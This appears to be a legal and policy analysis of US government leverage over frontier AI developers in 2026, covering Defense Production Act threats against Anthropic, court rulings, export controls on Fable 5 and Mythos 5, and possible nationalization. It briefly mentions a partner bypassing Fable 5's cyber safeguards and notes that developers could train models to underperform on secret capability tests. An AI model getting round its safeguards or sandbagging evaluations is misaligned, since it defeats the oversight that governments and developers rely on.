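Whether the government could have carried out its threat depends on what it would have ordered. Rozenshtein considers two possible demands, one for Claude without the contractual limits and one for a version of Claude that Anthropic has retrained to remove the model's own safeguards.

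If the Pentagon wanted only to remove the contract's limits on use, it could argue that it was ordering an existing product on new terms, because the model's weights and abilities would stay the same. Anthropic could answer that its usage rules are part of the service and that it sells no version without them, so the government would be ordering a new product.

The court case later showed that, on the Pentagon's systems, the limits on use existed only in the contract, which helps the government here. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon was using the model, so deleting the clauses would not have changed the software. This also means that the order would have given the Pentagon less than it might seem. The Pentagon already had a working copy, but it lacked permission to use it for everything and a claim to later models on the same terms.

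The case for letting the government change a supplier's terms depends on which Title I power it uses. The priority power is an awkward basis because a supplier can normally refuse a rated order if the buyer rejects its usual terms, though the Commerce Department can override the refusal. The allocation power explicitly covers conditions, and Rozenshtein thinks its broad wording arguably favours the government. He cites another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side had "a slam dunk". The Congressional Research Service reads Title I as also requiring the president to find the product scarce first, which would be difficult after Hegseth's remark about other vendors.

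A demand for retraining would look much more like an order for a new product. The court found that Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein discusses, argues that if Congress had wanted to require companies to supply things they don't ordinarily make, it would have said so clearly. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine also makes judges sceptical when officials claim vast powers from vague wording.

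The government can reply that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have long taken the broader view, and that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. It also has a stronger legal basis than the FBI had in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on an old procedural statute that gave it no power to compel production, and one magistrate judge in New York rejected its request.

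Anthropic might also have invoked free speech. If choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision, an order to retrain it would force the company to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

The government therefore had a fair case for changing the contract and a weak one for forcing Anthropic to retrain the model. In a shortage it would need to do neither, because it could use the Act to move to the front of the queue for a model the developer already sells. That is the best-established use of the Act, and Rozenshtein treats it as settled law.

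Hegseth could also benefit without going to court. Baker notes that a power can provide enough leverage just by being available, and several of Anthropic's rivals had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. If an order came, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a judge to block it within days.

### What happened instead

The Pentagon did not order Anthropic to do anything under the Act. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

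Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In late March, a judge in San Francisco blocked the government from acting while that case continued (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

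The San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising the government's views on AI, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. It also found that the designation violated the statute it was issued under. The threat to use the Defense Production Act counted against the government, because invoking the Act would have meant that the company was essential to national security. The court added that officials had later worked with Anthropic on its next model, Mythos, which seemed inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

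The Washington court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block uses the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

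These rulings did not test how far Title I reaches over AI, because the government had not issued a Title I order, but they show how a dispute over one could go. The San Francisco judge looked closely at the government's motives and found its four-page justification thin, while the majority in Washington accepted the Pentagon's judgement about a risk. Courts would probably defer in the same way to an order issued during an actual attack, at least in the first weeks, when it would matter most to customers abroad.

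### The Act's legal state in late 2026

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed on 30 September 2025. Agencies could no longer issue new rated contracts, but Haynes Boone advised that existing ones remained binding and that companies kept their protection from lawsuits. Agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under umbrella contracts that already had a rating. An administration that already had such a contract with an AI developer might therefore keep its priority over other customers during a lapse.

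Congress restored the powers that autumn with a short extension, then renewed them until 30 September 2026 in the annual defence act (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 2 September, the president signed a stopgap funding law that moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*; GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The government's strongest legal tool for a shortage of AI capacity is therefore currently set to lapse on that date unless Congress extends it again.

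The administration has meanwhile used Title III freely. On 22 October 2026 Trump announced $150 million under the Act to raise gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). That month the administration also announced $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces the money to a $1 billion fund in the 2025 budget law and describes announcements made alongside Republican candidates in close races. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) objects that administrations of both parties have stretched the definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries.

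If power lines and refineries count as national defence, data centres for frontier AI surely could too. A purchase commitment under Title III would let the government reserve future computing capacity, much as it reserved vaccine in 2020. The commitment would also add capacity, which a priority order alone does not.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would narrow the president's powers under Title I, which he can now use whenever he considers it necessary for national defence. Under the bill, he could use them only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that he had declared, or a public health emergency that the health secretary had determined. The bill would also extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the amount its fund may carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. A version submitted to the House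 Rules Committee (2026) in June, as an amendment to the defence bill, would also limit presidential control of the general civilian distribution of a material to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days.

The emergency condition would have made the February threat harder to carry out, since a disagreement about contract terms is not an emergency in any ordinary sense. It would be a much weaker limit in a crisis, because the president declares national emergencies himself. Presidents of both parties have renewed one declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. After such an attack on American hospitals, the president could probably use that declaration to put the hospitals first in line for a frontier model the same day. The time limit might protect foreign customers more than the emergency condition would, if the courts treated computing capacity as a "material".

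## Export controls on AI models and the US directive of June 2026

Unlike a priority order, an export control can block foreigners from using a model even when there is spare capacity, so it suits officials who think the model is dangerous. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export control to bar all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

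### How export law works

The Export Administration Regulations set out what American companies need a licence to send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so emailing a drawing abroad can count as an export.

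A company can also export technology without sending it out of the country. If an employee of a Boston company gives controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague who is not a permanent resident of the United States, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. This deemed export rule applies only when someone "releases" the technology to a foreign person, and much of the legal argument about AI models depends on what counts as a release.

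The bureau normally controls an item by adding it to a public list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau issued a rule that would have put the weights of the most advanced models on the list. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, saying that it "stifled American innovation", so the list had no entry for model weights in June 2026.

The bureau can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once and applies only to that company. The bureau does not have to publish a draft or invite comments, as it normally would for a new rule. It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

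According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments did not review the letter to Anthropic and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the bureau can require a licence without their agreement.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two provisions in the letter. One restricts exports that could serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls his use of the first provision odd, since he applied a rule about a few countries to people from all countries and did not explain which military use he feared. Four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked him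 what the factual basis was and whether he had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the second provision requires.

### Is using a model an export?

Someone in Paris who uses a closed model receives only its answers, so whether the developer has exported anything depends on what the law controls. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

| What counts as the export | Who would need a licence | Fit with existing law |
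|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who work with the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Good |
| Answers that help someone make or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks | Foreign users who would get such answers | Arguable |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Doubtful |

Export controls on model weights are the easiest to defend because the weights are the technology itself. But they would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

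The case against counting every use as an export starts with the meaning of "release". In a 2016 rule the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code, and so resembles a cloud customer much more than an engineer given a blueprint. Congress also seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would be unnecessary if the law already covered them, though legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power officials already claim.

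The government's best reply is that users can distill a model, meaning they train another model on its answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to its models. If someone can extract much of what makes a model valuable by asking it enough questions, selling access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why distillation, which takes similar effort, should make access to a model a deemed export.

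Officials could instead argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model explains how to build a regulated cyberattack tool, the explanation may be information "necessary" to develop that tool, and the user has certainly received it. This theory could justify a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's safeguards could not stop such answers. But Lutnick required a licence for the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the models might help someone build.

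Sanctions law is another possible basis for such controls, and the Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services to Russia. But the law has an exception for "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. The company Legion Legaltech raised that exception when it sued the government on 23 June over the directive. The controls ended a week later, so a court had little left to block.

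On these arguments, the government had good authority over Anthropic's foreign engineers, an arguable claim over answers that would help a foreign attacker, and a weak claim over a French accountant who wanted help with a spreadsheet, but Lutnick's letter covered all three.

### From the Mythos announcement to the shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to a limited group of partners, so that they could find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. By June several allied governments were relying on the model for this.

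The announcement changed American policy. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a process for new models:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", using classified tests.
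2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early.

Participation was to be voluntary, and the section ends by stating that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of models. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

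Three days later the administration issued a memorandum on AI in national security, directing agencies to ensure that no company could switch off or degrade an AI system that American personnel depended on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic do the same to America's allies.

On 9 June, before the voluntary process had been written, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cyber misuse and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive work.

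Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on the text, he required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. In export law, a foreign person can be an individual, company or government, and the term covers people living in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

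Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

### The return in stages

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked almost daily. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. He found that Anthropic had put appropriate safeguards in place, and he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list named more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Those institutions' foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's own. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce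 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

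Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, that it had restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, including foreign ones. Export controls no longer applied to the model by then, but the company was still discussing with officials who could have it.

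Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to its most capable later models and their safeguards, and to set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. Governments had to pay for reserved supply in the pandemic, whereas Anthropic offered to reserve compute during a dispute over whether it could sell its product at all.

### What each side gave as the reason

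Lutnick gave no reason in the first letter. The fullest account of the government's position came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose statements Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks said the weakness was serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

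Kessler would not tell the House committee whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, as *The Wall Street Journal* had reported. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carries out such evaluations, but the government has not published this one.

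Anthropic agreed that someone had found a way round the safeguards, but said on the day of the letter that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws it had exposed were minor and already known. Testers from the company, the US and British governments and private firms had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the launch without finding a general way round them. After two weeks of review, Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws.

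Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless requests from programmers more often. It also says the government's testers thought both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's evidence about how serious the bypass was is much more specific than the government's, although Anthropic is the party with the most to lose. If weaker models could really do what the bypass made possible, the cut-off prevented very little harm. The decision would then make sense only if officials believed that the bypass would also work for more dangerous tasks, and they had some reason to worry because the filter had already failed once. Anthropic's two public statements do not address Sacks's claim that it refused an earlier request. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick directly whether it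 had.

### Who lost access, and what it cost

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) first reported that the letter barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using the models. Because Anthropic could not separate them from its other customers, Americans lost access too. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

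Most users lost little, since they could go back to the model they had used a few days earlier. Organisations that used Mythos to search for security flaws were hurt more. Allied governments had been using it to check critical systems, and Axios reported that their cyber capabilities suffered. A defender who would have found and repaired a flaw in mid-June had to leave it open until July or later, while attackers using other tools were unaffected. The number of flaws involved is unknown, and most would not have led to an attack within three weeks. In a conflict, the same delay could do much more harm.

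Being an ally did not guarantee a place on the list either. Semafor reported that American officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company.

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that the government might be excluding some of the researchers who could fix the problem, and that a permanent rule of this kind would make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad. Anthropic was also in a delicate position because it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier. But its record listing in November suggests that investors did not hold the episode against it for long.

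### How this differed from a vaccine export ban

The EU's 2021 licensing scheme and the US directive have little in common, except that in each case a government tried to decide which foreigners could have a product that private companies made on its territory.

| | EU vaccine licensing, 2021 | US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Shortage | Danger |
| Legal form | Published regulation | Private letter to one company |
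| Foreign customers | Almost all got their shipments; poorer countries were exempt | None had access until the government relented |
| Effect at home | More vaccine for residents | Americans lost access too |
| Duration | 11 months | 18 days |
| Reason it ended | Production rose | Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and made promises |

The directive did not amount to hoarding in its first two weeks, because nobody in the United States received anything that foreigners had lost. The chips that had served Fable 5, for example, did not go to American hospitals. The directive came closer to hoarding on 26 June, when more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 while foreign partners remained cut off.

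The list was also unlike anything in the vaccine record, because officials chose by organisation, whereas a person's country of residence usually decided when they got a vaccine. A Brazilian engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, but an American at a French bank could not. A government that fears misuse has reason to choose organisations it knows, since it can hold them responsible for what their staff do. In a longer crisis, though, such a list would favour large firms with contacts in Washington over small hospitals abroad that may need the model more.

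The short duration of the controls is not reassuring by itself. They ended within three weeks partly because one company could make a specific repair. If officials had feared the model's general ability, and not a particular gap in its safeguards, there would have been no such simple fix. The Commerce Department could also restore access to the model as quickly as it had removed it, whereas India could not end its vaccine shortage by negotiation.

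### GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, on the same day that Lutnick approved the list for Mythos 5. The White House offices for cyber policy and science had asked the company to limit the initial release to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

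The government had approved the roughly 20 companies that got the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI also objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad, and said it should not become the normal way to release a model. On 8 July, after twelve days, the administration cleared a broad launch.

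The request to OpenAI involved no letter, licence or cited statute, and the company could in principle have refused. But it answered less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. Kessler told the House committee in July that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path.

OpenAI's test results suggest that officials had a security reason to ask. On one test of the ability to exploit software flaws, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with April's Mythos model. OpenAI still judged GPT-5.6 to be below the company's threshold for critical cyber risk, because the model found flaws in two web browsers but could not turn them into a complete attack under the test conditions.

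### The framework nobody outside has read

The voluntary process that Trump ordered in June met its 1 August deadline. The White House said the process was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

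Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. Allen (2026) describes the suit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September the group narrowed its request to the framework, the terms on which companies join a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, the documents that identify the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement.

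The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. Its index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Officials withheld it partly under the exemptions for classified information and privileged internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials refused to release the records despite the September agreement with the group.

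There is a good reason to keep the tests of cyber ability secret. Published tests would tell attackers which abilities the government worries about, and developers could train a model to do badly on them. These reasons do not explain why the list of partners and the legal authority must also be secret. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the process applies to their models.

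The secrecy also makes it hard to follow how the government has handled releases since August. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, wrote that month that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. That may be right, but the publicly known cases are from June. Unless a developer announces a delay, as OpenAI did, outsiders cannot tell whether a new model went through the process, how long the government held it, or which foreign customers had to wait.

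### Safety measure, punishment or licensing

Observers have interpreted the episode as a justified response to a dangerous model, as another move against a company the administration disliked, and as the start of a licensing system.

The directive has some points in its favour as a safety measure. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which had little to gain by exaggerating because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and rents it computing power. Officials who believed the warning could not spend months writing a rule while the model was available worldwide. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is very critical of the White House, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

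But an export control was a poor tool for the danger that Sacks described. It applies only to foreigners, and an American criminal could have used the same bypass. Lutnick's letter removed the danger only because Anthropic could not check nationality and had to shut Fable 5 off for everyone. Otherwise, the company could lawfully have kept the model running for Americans with its safeguards unrepaired. Comparable models from other developers also stayed on sale, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them similarly.

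That last point is the main evidence for the punishment reading. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since the contract dispute in February, and a federal judge later found that its earlier measures were unlawful retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the export control as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the decision "baffling" because the same administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China while cutting off close allies from a model.

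The treatment of OpenAI counts against at least the simple form of this reading. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government and still had to hold back its model for twelve days. An administration bent on harming Anthropic would also be unlikely to settle within three weeks for promises that largely extended what the company was already doing. But officials approached the two companies very differently. OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a threat of prosecution three days after its own. Hostility may explain why officials turned so quickly to the harshest tool they had, even if a real security concern made them act.

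The claim that the policy amounts to licensing concerns its result, so it does not depend on anyone's motives. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a think tank that generally favours new technology, argued on 26 June that the executive order had created a compulsory approval system while calling it voluntary. The Center for American Progress, on the left, reached the same conclusion in an article by Adam Conner, who sees a stark contradiction between the directive and the order's clause against licensing. Strictly, the two do not contradict each other, because the clause only states that this section of the order does not authorise licensing. The order leaves the departments' existing powers untouched, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

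By July the government had required a licence for two models and approved a list of users for one of them. It had also chosen or approved the first customers of a third model and cleared that model for general release. A licensing authority does most of these things, but it ordinarily also publishes its criteria and decisions and lets refused applicants appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the fact.

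This reading has the best support in the evidence and matters most for a future emergency. Officials have learned that a private letter can make a frontier model unavailable worldwide in an evening, and developers have learned to ask before they launch. Both lessons hold whether or not the June bypass was serious. A government short of computing capacity could use the same kind of letter, but it would have to invent a security reason, because the provisions Lutnick cited concern foreign military intelligence and national security, not shortages.

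Both Anthropic and its critics in Congress would accept some government power to block a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed one in an essay two days before the letter, with outside testing and protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. Those safeguards would mainly protect developers and American users. Foreign users, such as a hospital in Lyon or a ministry in Seoul, could still lose a model overnight and would have to rely on an American company to go to court.

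## Taking over an AI company

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department decided who could use Anthropic's two best models, although the government owned no shares in the company. With ownership, it could also appoint the managers, choose the research and keep the profits. But it would have to pay for the company, and it might lose the people who build the models.

### Degrees of control

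A government can control a developer to different degrees, from a duty to report on its models up to outright ownership.

| Degree of control | What the government gets | Closest American example by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Information about training and tests | The 2023 order, which Trump rescinded in 2025 |
| Security rules | A say in how the developer protects its weights and vets its staff | Anthropic's promises in June 2026 to fix security risks and report malicious use |
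| Release decisions | A say in who may use a model, and when | The list for Mythos 5 and the first partners for GPT-5.6 |
| Equity stake | Part of the profits and perhaps some votes | A stake in the chipmaker Intel, but none in a frontier developer |
| Single state-directed project | The choice of what to build, with pooled staff and compute | None |
| Full ownership | Everything the company owns, along with its debts | None |

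A government doesn't have to go through these in order. The US government, for instance, bought shares in Intel without gaining a say over who gets Intel's chips.

### The soft nationalization forecast

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that within a few years the US government would start a project for advanced AI modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Other researchers argued that year that he was wrong, and called their alternative "soft nationalization".

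They thought a full takeover unlikely because frontier AI, unlike nuclear research in the 1940s, already had more than $1 trillion of private money behind it and was part of the core business of companies such as Google and Microsoft. Officials would also fear that the country would lose its lead if developers stopped competing, and they could get most of what they wanted through milder measures. The researchers listed thirteen groups of these measures, including inspections, customer lists, limits on compute and seats on the board. They expected the government to use more of them, and harsher ones, as its security fears grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

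The forecast did well on which measures officials would take. The researchers expected officials to seek early access to models, approve a developer's customers and limit what foreigners could use, and American officials did all three in 2026. The researchers also listed minority stakes, which the government has so far taken only in companies other than frontier AI developers. As far as outsiders know, it has not put directors on a frontier developer's board, required permission for large training runs or demanded security clearances for AI researchers generally.

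It was less accurate about how government control would develop. The researchers described control growing step by step, but in 2025 the Trump administration dropped both the reporting requirement and the planned export controls on weights. In 2026 the administration went from an ultimatum over a contract to a worldwide cut-off in less than four months. The researchers had also expected Washington to avoid holding back American AI research, but the June directive locked Anthropic's own foreign staff out of the company's models.

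Some readers doubted in 2024 that the legal and economic obstacles would matter much if officials became convinced that superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task) was close. Defenders of the forecast replied that a government with that much control over the dangerous uses would gain little more from owning the company. Events in 2026 are consistent with that reply, but as far as anyone knows, the officials who wrote the June letters were worried about cyberattacks, a much smaller fear than superintelligence.

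### When a president may seize a company

The Defense Production Act does not currently let the government take a company, although Ackerman sees it as the way to confiscate the AI companies. Title II, as Congress passed it in 1950, let the president requisition property. When Congress renewed the Act in 1953, it let Title II expire, along with the powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and consumer credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

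Earlier presidents who took over companies usually acted under a specific law. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the Navy took over private radio stations under a 1912 law. That December, President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law because the companies could not handle wartime traffic. The owners kept their shares, and Congress guaranteed them a yearly payment based on their average operating income over the previous three years. The government returned the railways in March 1920, after running them had cost the Treasury more than $1 billion.

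The Navy wanted to keep control of radio in peacetime, but Congress refused. Officials worried that the best American transmitters would go to Marconi, a British company, so in 1919 the Navy encouraged General Electric to set up the Radio Corporation of America, a private company whose rules limited foreign ownership to 20%. A naval officer attended its board meetings. This is perhaps the closest American precedent for officials trying to keep a strategic technology from foreigners, and they accepted influence over a private company instead of government ownership.

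During the Second World War, laws passed in 1940 and 1943 let the US president take over plants that refused war orders or stopped work in a labour dispute, and the government seized dozens of them. In 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his Chicago office after he defied a federal labour ruling.

The main legal limit on a takeover comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court case. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but government lawyers told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the emergency, so Truman relied on his powers as president. The Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo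 Black wrote that a president's power to seize property must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. The companies got their mills back, and the workers struck for 53 days.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in Youngstown, the 1952 steel seizure case, has influenced later courts more than the majority opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. A president who seized a frontier developer today would have no clear statute to rely on, and opponents would point out that Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire in 1953.

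A few laws still allow seizure. The Military Selective Service Act lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but it covers articles and materials, terms that fit physical goods better than AI models. Communications law lets the government take control of communications facilities if the president proclaims a state or threat of war, but nobody has tested whether a data centre counts as one.

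Congress could also pass a new law quickly, as it did in March 2020 with a relief package worth about $2 trillion. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years doing technical work at a frontier developer, assumes that a sufficiently determined government would change the rules. That seems right for a crisis that lasts months, but in the first days of an attack, the president would have to use existing law.

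### What the owners would get

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. For a company with listed shares, the market price is the obvious starting point.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. The shares rose 17% on 19 November, their first day of trading, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. The table shows roughly what buying part or all of the company would cost at those prices.

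| Share price | 5% | 50% | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $75 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Close on 19 November | $88 billion | $875 billion | $1.75 trillion |
| 4 December | $108 billion | $1.08 trillion | $2.17 trillion |

The December price for the whole company is about 30% of annual federal spending and about $670 billion more than the offer price. The government would also take on the company's obligations. Anthropic's November stock-market filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

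Officials might lower a company's price before buying it. jhallard expects even the threat of a seizure to reduce the value of every frontier developer, since investors would no longer be sure that the companies would keep their technology. Courts generally try to ignore changes in value caused by a planned taking, but they would struggle to separate those from the effect of, say, a lost military contract.

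Ackerman would pay the owners nothing. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and regards private control of it as a question of sovereignty. He contrasts his plan with the French nationalizations of the 1980s, in which the state paid large sums for the companies it took. American courts have let governments ban or destroy dangerous things without compensating the owners. But a state that keeps a model and runs it is putting the property to public use, and the Fifth Amendment requires compensation for property taken for public use.

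A government could take over a developer more cheaply by running it for a time and leaving the shares with their owners, as Wilson did with the railways. Wilson's formula, which was based on three years of operating income, would pay little or nothing to a developer that had lost money throughout that period. The courts would probably require more. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owner of an Omaha laundry, which the army had run for most of the war, was entitled to payment for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant.

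The government could also copy the weights without taking over the company. The developer would still have its model and its customers, so its loss might be no more than the price of a licence, unless the copy leaked. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. It also held that a company has no claim to compensation if it hands them over in return for permission to sell, knowing how the government may use them. Congress could therefore probably make access to the weights a condition of releasing a model and owe developers little or nothing.

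### What the government would get

The government could take the weights within hours because they are only files. Data centres are harder to take. If the government seized Anthropic, it would also have to take over or give orders to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent chips to the company.

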